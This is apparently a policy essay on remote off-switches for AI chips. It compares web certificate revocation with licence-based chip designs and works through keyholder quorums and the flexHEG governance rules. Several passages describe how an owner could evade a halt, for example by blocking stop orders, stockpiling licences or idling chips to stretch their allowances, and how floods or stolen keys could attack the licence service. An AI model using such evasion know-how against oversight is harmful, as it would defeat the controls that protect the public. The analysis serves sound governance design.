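A CA may run the test as a discussion exercise or a simulation, without revoking any certificate in use. This can reveal an outdated contact list, but not whether a hospital or a bank can install thousands of new certificates overnight. Custodians of halt keys could go further by regularly stopping and restarting a few working chips, with their owners' agreement.

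### Browser makers as judges

Browser makers have removed CAs based in the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, Hungary and India without a treaty or a court case. They can do this because each controls its own software, and a CA that even one major browser rejects is of little use to a public website. The eMudhra keys stopped working in the four main root stores within three days. Governments would have needed far longer to agree on any of these removals.

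Google and Mozilla have also explained their decisions better than many regulators do. Mozilla let Symantec answer every charge and dropped the charges it could not support. Google put its first proposal up for public comment and then changed it substantially. However, the comments did not bind Google. It skipped its usual formal approval step for Chrome changes when it settled on its final plan, treating the matter as a "product-level decision". A CA that disagrees can appeal to no independent body except the ordinary courts.

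The four organisations that matter most are all American, and three of them are among the largest companies in the world. The removals show little national bias, since the two biggest targets, Symantec and Entrust, were also American. But governments such as China's and India's have no formal say in decisions that could disable their countries' websites, and they would be right to worry about what the four might do under pressure from Washington. Some governments have responded with laws that require browsers to accept certain certificates.

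Browser makers' commercial interests are another problem. Google runs its own CA, and Mozilla helped found Let's Encrypt, a free CA that competes with those that charge. There is no good evidence that either wanted to remove Symantec to benefit these CAs, and Symantec's failures were real. The most visible commercial pressure worked in Symantec's favor. Browser makers did not want to lose users by breaking popular sites, so Symantec's size gave it time that a small CA might not have received.

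This arrangement is tolerable for the web because a mistaken removal is fairly easy to work around. A website can buy a certificate from another CA, and a company can override the decision on its own machines. If a few chip makers had similar power over who could halt AI chips, the chips' owners would have neither option, so they would have much stronger grounds to demand a right of appeal, published criteria and a say for countries other than the United States.

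## Should a chip wait for an order to stop, or need permission to keep running?

If a chip's owner may not want it to stop, the chip should need permission to keep running, in the form of a licence that expires unless it is renewed. A stop order works only if it reaches the chip, and the owner controls the chip's network connections. An owner who blocks messages to a licensed chip also blocks its renewals, so the chip stops when the licence runs out. However, a long network fault will also stop the chips of innocent owners. Web browsers had a similar problem with cancelled certificates. For years they relied on checks that an attacker could block, and the industry is now moving towards certificates that expire quickly.

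### When messages cannot get through

Suppose a halt authority wants to stop the chips in ten data centres, but one is offline. If the chips stop only when ordered to, those in the offline data centre keep running, and the authority cannot easily tell whether a cable broke or the owner unplugged it. If the chips need licences, they stop when their licences are used up, whatever caused the disconnection. If the authority itself collapsed, chips that wait for stop orders would run indefinitely, while chips that need licences would all eventually halt.

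Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call a licence that the authority can decline to renew "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip and could block any "stop" signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that the chips may be in unknown places, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that software and firmware limits on what a chip can do are hard to secure against a determined owner, especially if they are not tied to licences that expire.

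A chip could instead check a server for a stop order at regular intervals, but its designers must still decide what it does when no reply comes.

### How browsers handled a missing reply

Browser makers faced the same choice with revoked certificates. For years, the major desktop browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the CA's server whether a certificate had been revoked. If the server didn't reply, a browser could refuse the connection (hard-fail) or continue as if the certificate were good (soft-fail).

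Browsers used soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, explains why. Checks often failed for innocent reasons. For example, a hotel's Wi-Fi may make guests log in on a secure page while blocking all other traffic, including the check on that page's certificate. According to a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker, about 10% of checks fail because of network errors. Hard-fail would also have made the CAs' servers attractive targets, since overwhelming one of them could have made many websites unreachable.

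But soft-fail protected almost nobody from a deliberate attack. For *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011), Langley routed browsers through a small program that answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox on Windows only dropped the special display for Extended Validation certificates, and Chrome on Windows and Mac showed a warning that many people would probably ignore.

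An attacker who wants to use a revoked certificate must already be able to intercept the victim's traffic, and can usually block the revocation check too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks were also slow, taking a median of about 0.3 seconds and a mean of nearly a second, and they revealed to the CA which sites people visited.

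Google therefore planned to drop most online checks from Chrome and send browsers a list of important revocations instead. An attacker can block the list too, but must do so continuously from the moment of the revocation, not just during the attack. Mozilla later extended this approach to every revoked certificate in the public logs. *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox now downloads a compressed record of these revocations and updates it every 12 hours. The record covers about four million certificates and uses about 300 kilobytes of data a day. Chrome's list uses twice as much data and covers about 1% of those certificates.

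CRLite is good evidence that revocation can work, but it works because Firefox users want the revocation list and few attackers can keep it from them for days. A chip's owner could keep a list of stop orders from the chip for years. Designers could make the chip refuse to run without a recent list, but the list would then effectively be an operating licence.

CAs are meanwhile closing their online checking services. Let's Encrypt turned its service off on 6 August 2025, primarily to protect users' privacy (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Google's CA set 1 May 2026 as the date for removing its support (Google Trust Services, 2025, *October 2025*).

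### Certificates that expire sooner

In 2011, Langley had suggested an alternative: certificates that lasted only a few days. A CA could then cancel one by not renewing it, and an attacker would gain nothing by blocking messages. A CA could also be down for six hours without anyone noticing, though an outage of several days would cause trouble. The DNS root already relied on this principle, with signatures that expire after a few weeks.

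The web has moved in this direction slowly. In April 2025, CAs and browser makers voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of a certificate in stages. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all in favour. The ballot argues that revocation depends on several parties acting in time, whereas expiry dates are "incredibly reliable". Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out the schedule:

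| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

DigiCert will cut its maximum certificate lifetime to 99 days on 1 March 2027, two weeks before the next reduction is due. Let's Encrypt is well ahead of the schedule. Its certificates last 90 days by default, and it will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

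Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has also offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours, a little under seven days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says the reason is that revocation is unreliable, so a stolen key can remain useful to an attacker until the certificate expires. Website owners must opt in to the short lifetime, except that it is mandatory for certificates that name a numerical internet address. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make it the default, because many owners have not fully automated their renewals.

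Even an organisation that strongly favours short lifetimes has therefore stopped at six days and made six-day certificates optional. Renewal should be easier to automate for AI chips, since a data centre's professional staff run thousands of similar devices. A halt authority could still copy the gradual schedule, starting with licences that last months and shortening them as operators and its own staff gain experience.

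### How Petrie's off-switch works

Petrie's 2025 design is the most detailed published plan for a chip that needs licences. It puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks all over the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data from one part of the chip to another, and works independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the block does not perform its task.
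2. The block generates a 128-bit random number. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the licence with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the signature and the number are right, the block adds a specified amount to its allowance.
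5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops performing its task until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. Once a block has accepted a licence, it generates a new number for the next one, and the old licence no longer matches. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible numbers, so the chance of a repeat is negligible if the generator works properly. Generators sometimes fail, as the eight weak keys at eMudhra showed, and Petrie suggests giving some blocks a counter instead.

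Most of a block's transistors check signatures. A compact circuit for this needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie estimates the whole block at under 40,000. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of its transistors.

The large number of blocks is meant to make tampering impractical. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks on each chip without damaging the working circuits next to them. The design aims to prevent even a secret project with a billion dollars from doing this on 10,000 chips or more. Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the whole chip, with no tamper-proof case around them. Petrie lists secure enclosures among the possible additions. A flaw in the blocks could also stop chips that are authorized to run.

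An earlier design by the same researcher, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), could add licences to some existing chips through a firmware update, but with weaker protection against physical attack. Each licence specifies a chip, a serial number and a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under seven days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

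The chip in the 2024 design accepts any licence with a higher serial number than the last, so owners could save up licences and keep running after a halt. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its licences before issuing more. The random numbers in the 2025 design make stockpiling harder, because the authority cannot sign a licence until the block has generated its number. For the same reason, the authority cannot sign licences in advance to cover a crisis, the way ICANN signed nine months of root keys in April 2020, so it has to be able to sign whenever chips need to renew.

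### An allowance of work instead of time

The allowance in Petrie's 2025 design is measured in computation, whereas certificates expire on a set date. A block with a week's allowance will stop after a week at full speed, or after about a month if the chip runs a quarter of the time. The chip therefore doesn't have to rely on a clock, which its owner might set back.

It also means that a refusal to renew limits how much work the chips can still do, but not when they stop. That is adequate for preventing a large training run, which needs a lot of computation, but much less so for stopping a dangerous model that already exists and can run on a small share of the owner's chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips with an average of 5.25 days of work left on each, and the model needs 1,000 of them. The owner could use 1,000 chips at a time, leave the rest switched on but idle, and run the model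 for 525 days after the authority stopped issuing licences.

Counting clock cycles, as in the 2024 design, would help if the count continued while a chip was idle. The owner could slow the clock to make the allowance last longer, but the chip would also work more slowly. The authority also has to track how much allowance it gives out, because Petrie does not set a maximum and an owner who asked for licences more often than necessary could otherwise build up a reserve.

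### How long should a licence last?

Suppose every chip works at full speed, so that a seven-day licence lasts seven days. Each chip requests a renewal when 3.5 days remain, and the authority tops it up to seven, so a chip always has between 3.5 and 7 days left. If the authority refuses all renewals, the first chips stop after 3.5 days and the last after seven. A network outage has the same effect, because the chips receive no renewals in either case. An outage of up to 3.5 days stops no chips. If the chips' renewal times are evenly spread, an outage of five days stops about 43% of them, and one of seven days stops them all.

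With ten-minute licences, the authority could halt every chip within ten minutes, but an outage of just over five minutes would begin to halt chips by accident. The table also gives the number of signatures the authority would need to make, assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and a separate licence for every block. Petrie uses these figures to estimate how many licences the system would issue.

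| Licence lasts | Chips stop after a refusal | Longest outage that stops none | Signatures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 to 7 days later | 3.5 days | About 3,300 |
| 1 day | 12 to 24 hours later | 12 hours | About 23,000 |
| 10 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes later | 5 minutes | About 3.3 million |

Whatever the licence lifetime, chips cannot keep running through an outage longer than the time it takes to halt them. Renewing more often brings them closer to that limit. If chips renewed their seven-day licences every day, they could keep running through a six-day outage, and all of them would still stop within seven days of a refusal to renew. Daily renewal would require more signatures, and no chip would stop until six days after the refusal.

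Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or deliver licences another way, such as by satellite or on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes that chips could request extensions digitally or through messages carried by people. Alternative delivery and hand-carried messages would be of little use with ten-minute licences.

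Some researchers want very fast control. In a talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) suggested that chips might receive new signed rules every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. Dalrymple also wanted the system to work in buildings where data can enter but not leave, a sensible precaution around a dangerous model. Petrie's off-switch could not work there as designed, because each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to get its licences. Petrie concedes that this may worry operators of isolated data centres.

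Short licences would also make the licence service a target, for the reason Langley gave against hard-fail. An attacker could stop a rival's chips without stealing a key, by flooding the service with traffic. With ten-minute licences, the flood would need to last a little over five minutes. With seven-day licences, it would need to last more than 3.5 days, while engineers worked to restore the service. A power cut at the data centre is a risk with licences of any length. A chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts, so a chip that loses power while the licence service is down stays off until the service is back.

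The number of signatures also affects custody. ICANN can gather people from several countries to use the root key because it does so only about four times a year. Nobody could hold a key ceremony for each of 3,300 signatures a second, or even for each daily batch. If one signature could cover all the blocks on a chip, the rate for seven-day licences would drop to about three a second, but a machine would still have to sign around the clock. The keyholders could decide whether the machine may continue for another week or month, much as ICANN's ceremonies approve the keys that Verisign uses every day, but they could not examine each licence. If the machine could sign for a month without them, they would also need a quick way to switch it off. Otherwise, the halt would take a month however short the licences were.

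Letting chips do some useful work without a licence would also reduce the harm from an accidental halt. Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset", a set of uses that a chip still permits when its licence expires. It might allow small groups of chips to run anything, or large groups to run particular models that authorities have approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model during an outage. The baseline would also limit the power of whoever issues the licences, which should make the system more acceptable to countries that do not control it. But the authority could not reliably make owners install corrections to the baseline, so a loophole might stay open for as long as the chips lasted. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous when the authority could no longer withdraw its approval.

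### Combining the two designs

A chip could need a licence to run and also obey stop orders. It would set its allowance to zero when it received a valid stop order, and would start again only with a licence issued after that order. Owners who cooperate could then stop their chips within seconds. An owner who blocked the order could keep running only until the allowance already on the chips ran out, because the authority would refuse to renew it. Chips could also send back a signed confirmation that they had stopped, so inspectors could first visit the data centres that had not confirmed.

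Combining licences with stop orders would let the authority issue fairly long licences and still halt chips quickly in most places. It would also let a thief with the authority's key stop chips quickly, whereas with licences alone the thief could only keep them running. Designers could reduce this danger by requiring a different key for stop orders.

Inspectors already in the building could cut its power instead of sending a signed order. That would also stop any other important computers there, so Scher and Thiergart recommend housing AI chips separately. Or inspectors could unplug only the AI servers and use cameras to check that they stay unplugged. With Petrie's design, a brief power cut would be enough, because the chips would lose their allowances and could not restart without new licences.

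The authority could also shorten licences when a crisis seemed likely, since each licence sets how much work it allows. Chips would keep the licences they had already received, so moving from seven-day to one-day licences could take most of a week. The authority would therefore have to act on early warnings, some of which would prove false. Stop orders require no such preparation once the chips support them, which is another reason to have them as well.

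## Who should hold the halt keys, and how many must agree?

Governments that do not take orders from one another are probably the best keyholders for a halt key that works across borders, provided each keeps trained staff on duty around the clock. With seven governments, a quorum of four is a reasonable starting point, because a smaller quorum could let a few allies act alone and a larger one could let them block everyone else. ICANN's volunteers are a good model for checking that staff sign the right message, but they have never had to decide whether an emergency is real.

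### What it takes to block

With a quorum of k of n, any k keyholders can produce a signature. Any n − k + 1 can prevent one, because only k − 1 are then left. If the quorum is three of seven, as for switching on the root key, five people must refuse. If it is five of seven, as for recovering its backups, three are enough. Under a stop order the people who refuse prevent a halt, and under licensing they cause one:

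| Design and quorum | To halt the chips | To keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order, 3 of 7 | 3 must sign | 5 must refuse |
| Stop order, 5 of 7 | 5 must sign | 3 must refuse |
| Operating licence, 3 of 7 | 5 must refuse | 3 must sign |
| Operating licence, 5 of 7 | 3 must refuse | 5 must sign |

Any three keyholders can therefore halt the chips under either a three-of-seven stop order or a five-of-seven licence. But if keyholders do not answer, a halt becomes less likely under stop orders and more likely under licensing.

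Chips that need licences and also obey stop orders have two quorums, one for stopping them and one for allowing the licence machine to restart them. If the two quorums add up to more than the number of keyholders, any group that can stop the chips shares at least one member with any group that can restart them. If three of seven keyholders can stop the chips and four can restart them, three could act within minutes and the other four could undo the halt if they thought it mistaken. That would suit an emergency, though the designers would have to limit how often the same three could repeat the order. If restarting took five, three keyholders could stop the chips and keep them stopped, because the other four would be too few to restart them.

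### Too few or too many

Suppose each of seven keyholders is reachable in time with probability 0.7, and an attacker controls each with probability 0.1. If the keyholders are independent, the probability that at least k are reachable is the sum of C(7, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(7 − i) for i from k to 7, where p is 0.7 and C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from seven. The same formula with p equal to 0.1 gives the probability that an attacker controls at least k keyholders.

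| Quorum | Enough are reachable | Attacker can sign | Attacker can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 99.6% | 15% | 0.0006% |
| 3 of 7 | 97% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 87% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 65% | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 33% | 0.0006% | 15% |

Raising the quorum from three to five makes a forged stop order about 145 times less likely. But the chance that too few keyholders can assemble rises from 3% to 35%, and an attacker can block a rightful halt much more easily. If chips instead need signed licences to keep running, an attacker who can sign can keep forbidden chips running, and one who can block signing can shut down legitimate chips. Missing a quorum is less serious when licences last for days, because the keyholders can try again before the chips stop.

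These probabilities are only illustrations. Reachability is much easier to improve than honesty. A volunteer may be asleep or on a plane, but an office can pay staff to work night shifts. If each keyholder were an office that answered 95% of the time, a quorum of five would form 99.6% of the time instead of 65%, so a larger quorum would be practical.

Requiring every key holder to take part is usually a mistake. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election and split the key for decrypting the result among three trustees. All three had to take part, so that no two could collude, according to the association's statement in *When your security is too secure*. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost their part and the association had to annul the election. Turner, a journalist at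 the technology site Digit, reported that the association would switch to requiring two of the three trustees and give them clearer written procedures.

If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, the chance of a failed count drops from 3% to 0.03%, but any two trustees can now collude. The association could vote again, but chips that depended on a lost licence key might never run again. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places as well as using a quorum.

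### Keyholders who fail together

Like ICANN's one-in-a-million target, the calculations above assume that keyholders fail independently. At the 5% dishonesty rate in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020), an earlier edition of its practice statement, the chance that three or more of a site's seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, or one in 270. Meeting the target therefore also depends on an attack requiring dishonest staff in several separate roles.

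States share alliances, suppliers and enemies, so their keys may not be compromised independently. Suppose three of the seven keyholders are close allies, and an attacker has a 0.1 probability of controlling all three and otherwise controls none of them. The chance that the attacker can sign with a quorum of three rises from 2.6% to about 10%, because the allies can form a quorum by themselves. With a quorum of five, it rises about 30-fold, from 0.02% to 0.5%.

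If k of n keyholders must sign, a bloc of b keyholders can neither reach the quorum alone nor block it alone when b < k ≤ n − b. With seven keyholders and a bloc of three, four is the only quorum that meets both conditions. If the bloc has four members, no quorum does. States negotiating over halt keys should therefore count blocs as well as members, and would have to guess which states will stay aligned for as long as the chips last.

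Some attacks bypass the keyholders. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) lists a "broken algorithm" alongside theft as a way to lose control of the root key. An attacker who can calculate the private key needs no keyholder's consent, however large the quorum. Petrie suggests that each chip contain blocks with different signature algorithms, so that breaking one algorithm would not unlock the other blocks. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from a theft.

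### Three ways to share a signature

A group can share the power to sign by splitting one key, by using several keys, or by signing jointly with a key that nobody ever puts together.

The usual way to split a key is a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives each person one of the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two points determine the line, and so the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. For a quorum of k, the computer uses a curve of degree k − 1 instead of a line. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime.

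If a halt key is split among several holders, some device has to rebuild the whole key when the group wants to sign. Whoever controls that device could keep a copy and sign later without the quorum.

With separate signatures, each party has its own private key, which never leaves its equipment. The chip stores all n public keys and acts on a message that carries at least k valid signatures. This is simple and shows who signed. But the chip has to store more keys and check more signatures, which would be a burden for thousands of tiny security blocks. Changing a keyholder also means changing which keys the chip accepts.

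Threshold signatures avoid most of that burden. Each keyholder uses a share of the key to compute part of a signature, and software combines the parts into one ordinary signature. RSA, the method behind the root key, makes this simple when everyone in the group must take part. An RSA signature is the message's hash h raised to a secret power d, again keeping only the remainder. If three people hold shares that add up to d, each raises h to their own share, and multiplying the results gives h^d. Nobody has to reveal a share or assemble d. Quorums smaller than the whole group need shares like Shamir's.

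The chip checks one signature against one public key, so its circuits can stay small. But the signature does not show who took part, and the procedures are complicated enough that experts can get them wrong. The parties must also generate the key shares jointly, because a machine that created the key and then divided it would have held the whole key.

ICANN normally keeps the root key whole inside a hardware security module (HSM), and the officers' cards only switch the module on. ICANN splits just the key that decrypts the backups. In 2008 the US government considered an option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organisations would each have held a fragment of the root key itself.

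ICANN also keeps the cards in the same building as the HSM so that staff can use the key in an emergency, according to a Crypto Officer's 2015 account for the Internet Society. That is adequate for the root key, because abuse would leave traces and damage ICANN's reputation. Rival governments need stronger protection, because the host government could halt everyone's chips and the others could only complain afterwards. The governments should use separate signatures if the chips can handle them and threshold signatures otherwise, and each should keep its signing device on its own territory.

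### The flexHEG rules

The most detailed published rules for sharing this kind of power come from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A flexHEG is a proposed security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with an AI chip, that can enforce rules about what the chip computes. The states or blocs whose signatures are needed to change the rules are called approvers. The basic version has three rules:

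- Every approver must sign a change.
- Each version of the rules expires, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a current version locks down.
- A majority of approvers, or some other fraction, can extend the version already in force.

Aarne and Petrie require unanimity so that no group can use the chips for its own political ends. But unanimity also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are, and a larger group is more likely to include one that worries very little. More approvers also take longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's position, which would give those states a stake without adding many vetoes.

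Aarne and Petrie's main alternative is voting, in which a change needs k of n votes. A majority could throttle a type of chip that one country depends on, perhaps to force it to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone. They put this at n − k votes, but the others would then have k, enough to pass the change, so a state would need n − k + 1. They also see an advantage in voting, because a large majority could restrain one state that was becoming too powerful. States might accept this if they did not know which of them would become too powerful.

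Expiry makes owners install new rules, but if every approver had to sign each renewal, any one of them could threaten to lock down the world's chips unless it got concessions. The threat would be most serious from a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because a lockdown would then hurt only its rivals. The power to extend the old rules is meant to prevent such threats.

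Aarne and Petrie point out that it is hard to choose what fraction of approvers must sign an extension. If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If a majority of three approvers must sign, two can refuse together and make demands of the third. As a partial remedy, each approver could keep its key in a device that numbers whatever it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details. An extension also does not fix a flaw, so a state exploiting one could still veto the repair.

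These rules would be poorly suited to an emergency halt. With five approvers, a new rule that stopped the chips would need all five signatures, and an unwilling owner could avoid installing it until the old version expired, up to three months later. Three approvers could also cause a lock-down by refusing an extension, but only when the old version expired. Halting the chips within days would require separate operating licences or a much shorter expiry period.

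For licences, Aarne and Petrie describe a variant in which a signature from any one of several major states keeps a chip running. This quorum of one protects very well against a wrongful halt, because the chip stops only if all of those states refuse to sign. It could still stop a terrorist group or a company that no government was willing to support, but not a government's own project, because that government would sign its own licences. An attacker would also need to control only one signatory. With seven states and the 0.1 probability used above, the chance that an attacker controls at least one is 52%.

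Petrie and colleagues mention the opposite arrangement, in which all the governments or a majority must sign. Unanimous licensing would let any one state halt the others' chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar mutual veto between blocs. They expect it would seldom be used but would give countries that are behind in AI a way to make the leaders slow down or share technology. That might stabilise relations between two blocs that fear each other equally. With seven states, a coup, a hacked ministry or an unrelated quarrel involving any one of them could stop the chips, so a majority quorum seems safer.

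### Volunteers or governments?

ICANN's volunteers attest to a routine act. Kolkman (2017), in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful". APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), another officer's account, describes the volunteers checking seals and serial numbers. An honest person with good eyesight and some technical knowledge can do this well. In 2010, ICANN also tried to keep the volunteers independent of the root's government overseer, the US Department of Commerce, and IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* barred anyone affiliated with it.

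Halt keyholders would have a harder job than ICANN's officers. If they had to judge the emergency themselves, they would need evidence about a dangerous AI system, some of it secret, and the expertise to assess it within hours. If they only carried out the halt authority's decision, they would need to confirm that the order was genuine and within the authority's powers, which is much closer to what ICANN's officers do.

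Keyholders should normally carry out the halt authority's decision and refuse only on a short list of grounds, such as an invalid vote or an order covering chips outside the agreement. If they could refuse for any reason, the halt authority would have to persuade them as well as its own members while the chips kept running. But obedient keyholders are a weak check on a bad decision, so the halt authority's voting rules would have to provide most of that protection.

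Volunteers are poorly placed to resist pressure. A halt could cost companies billions of dollars or cripple a military project, and a government that wanted to prevent one could threaten a keyholder's family, cancel their passport or order them not to take part. The volunteer might give in secretly, and the other keyholders would still believe they were independent.

A state's delegate would openly follow instructions, so everyone could plan for it. Governments can also provide guards, secure communications and night shifts, and other governments can negotiate with one that refuses. A state whose own chips are the target will probably refuse, so the quorum must be reachable without it. If five of seven must agree, that state needs only two allies to block a stop order, compared with three if four must agree.

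Adding delegates from the same country does not add independent opinions. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each state's votes to independent representatives, but expect governments to force them to vote together. Extra people are still useful as substitutes when someone is ill, though not when their government orders them all to refuse. Suppose each of seven states has three officers, any two of whom can use its key, and each officer is reachable with probability 0.7. Each state is then reachable with probability 0.78, and a quorum of five states forms 82% of the time, compared with 65% if each state had only one officer.

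Volunteers could still be useful as witnesses. Each government's signing room could have a few independent experts from other countries, who would confirm what its officers signed and whether anyone threatened them. The witnesses would hold no keys, so kidnapping one would not help an attacker sign.

### Which ceremony practices survive an emergency?

ICANN schedules its key ceremonies in advance. IANA's policy requires the organisation to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice, and even an emergency ceremony would take two or three days to assemble. A group that had to stop a dangerous AI system could not wait for its members to fly in, so they would have to sign from their own countries. Because they could not watch each other in person, they would need video links like the one ICANN's officers used in 2020.

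Scripts are the part of a key ceremony that would carry over best to an emergency halt, because the keyholders can agree on them years in advance. An emergency script should be short and make each officer confirm who issued the order, which chips it covers and when it ends. The signing device should display those details itself, so that officers do not have to trust the attached computer.

Stop orders, at least, would have to be issued without advance notice or a live broadcast, because either would give an uncooperative owner time to disconnect the chips or copy the model elsewhere. Witnesses and cameras could remain, as ICANN's own emergency plans show. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to work outside the guarded sites, and even with a temporary new key, but still requires them to film the event and write formal statements.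 ICANN evidently considers this record more important than almost every other safeguard.

A halt key shared by governments would need a different rule for who may approve such shortcuts. Under the 2020 practice statement, ICANN's management approves departures from the normal controls, which must be documented and go no further than necessary. Governments would want to agree on the permitted shortcuts beforehand, because anyone able to waive the rules during a crisis could also waive the quorum.

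Rehearsals matter more for a halt key than for the root key. ICANN would notice a lost root key at the next quarterly ceremony at the latest. A halt key might go unused for a decade, and its keyholders might discover a forgotten password only during an emergency. They could prevent this by regularly signing an order that halts only a few test chips. Unannounced drills would also show how often a quorum forms within an hour, which would be much better evidence than a guessed probability of 0.7.

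The keyholders can delay publishing the record of a halt, but they should not be free to decide later what to publish. They could release a hash of the video, the script and the signed order as soon as the chips had stopped. Once they published the files, anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had altered them. An agreement could set the release date in advance and let inspectors from every member state see the secret parts sooner. Copies should be kept in several countries. ICANN already keeps one copy of its audit logs with the signing equipment and another off site.

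ICANN's plan for a stolen or lost root key requires staff to create an interim key within 48 hours by the "best available means" if they cannot arrange a ceremony quickly enough, and then to hold a proper ceremony within 90 days. Halt keyholders could follow a similar rule with a shorter deadline. A stop order signed in a hurry might expire after one week unless a full meeting with all the usual witnesses confirmed it. Once it expired, the chips could receive licences again.

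## Could chips stop trusting a halt authority that fails?

Chips could stop trusting a failed halt authority only if their designers had given someone, before manufacture, the power to change which keys the chips accept. Whoever has that power has more control than the holders of the halt keys, because they can install a key of their own. The power probably belongs with a large majority of the governments that hold the halt keys. That majority could replace one or two members that had failed, but no rule inside the chip could safely remove a captured majority.

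### Who would do the browser maker's job?

Google could stop trusting Symantec because it controls Chrome's list of trusted authorities, and Chrome's users did not want to accept false certificates. Nobody is in that position for an AI chip. The chip's owner has the strongest interest in removing an abusive halt authority, but an owner who could do that would also remove a good one as soon as it ordered a halt.

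A manufacturer could make some chips stop trusting a halt authority by updating their firmware, much as a browser maker drops a certificate authority (CA). These chips, including the H100, run only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer can rewrite any check that the firmware performs. But the manufacturer depends on chip owners for its income, and its home government can give it orders. If seven governments shared a halt key, the one with power over the manufacturer could override the other six.

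A state that hosts data centres would have the same temptation as an owner whenever a halt threatened its own projects. The remaining option is the other keyholders. They have good reason to want a failed colleague removed and already have procedures for signing together, but they may be the ones who have failed.

### Fixed keys and replaceable keys

Petrie's off-switch stores its public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the pattern the factory prints on the silicon. The alternative was to write them after manufacture into antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently changes. Petrie chose mask ROM because it makes loading a wrong key harder, whether by accident or on purpose, but nobody can remove a key from it. If the custodian turned out to be corrupt, the chips would accept its signatures until their owners scrapped them.

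If owners could change the keys themselves, they could escape any halt by installing their own. A compromise is for the chip to accept a change only from a named group. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a chip that stores a list of authorised signers and a number k. The chip installs an update if it carries valid signatures from at least k different people on the list. An update can change the list or k itself.

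The chip must also store a record of which list is newest, in memory that the owner cannot reset. Otherwise the owner could reload an old list and bring back a discarded authority. The main version of Petrie's security block has no memory that could keep this record without power. Designers would have to add such memory to thousands of blocks or keep the list in one central processor, which would give attackers a single target.

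Getting the change onto the chip is harder. Browser updates arrive automatically and users rarely object, but a chip's owner controls what reaches it, so the outcome depends on how the authority failed. If it halted chips without good reason, owners would rush to install the update removing it. If it granted licences it should have refused, the owners who benefited would ignore the update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify the oldest version of the rules a chip may use, which would force owners to update. But a corrupt authority would keep issuing licences that allowed the old version.

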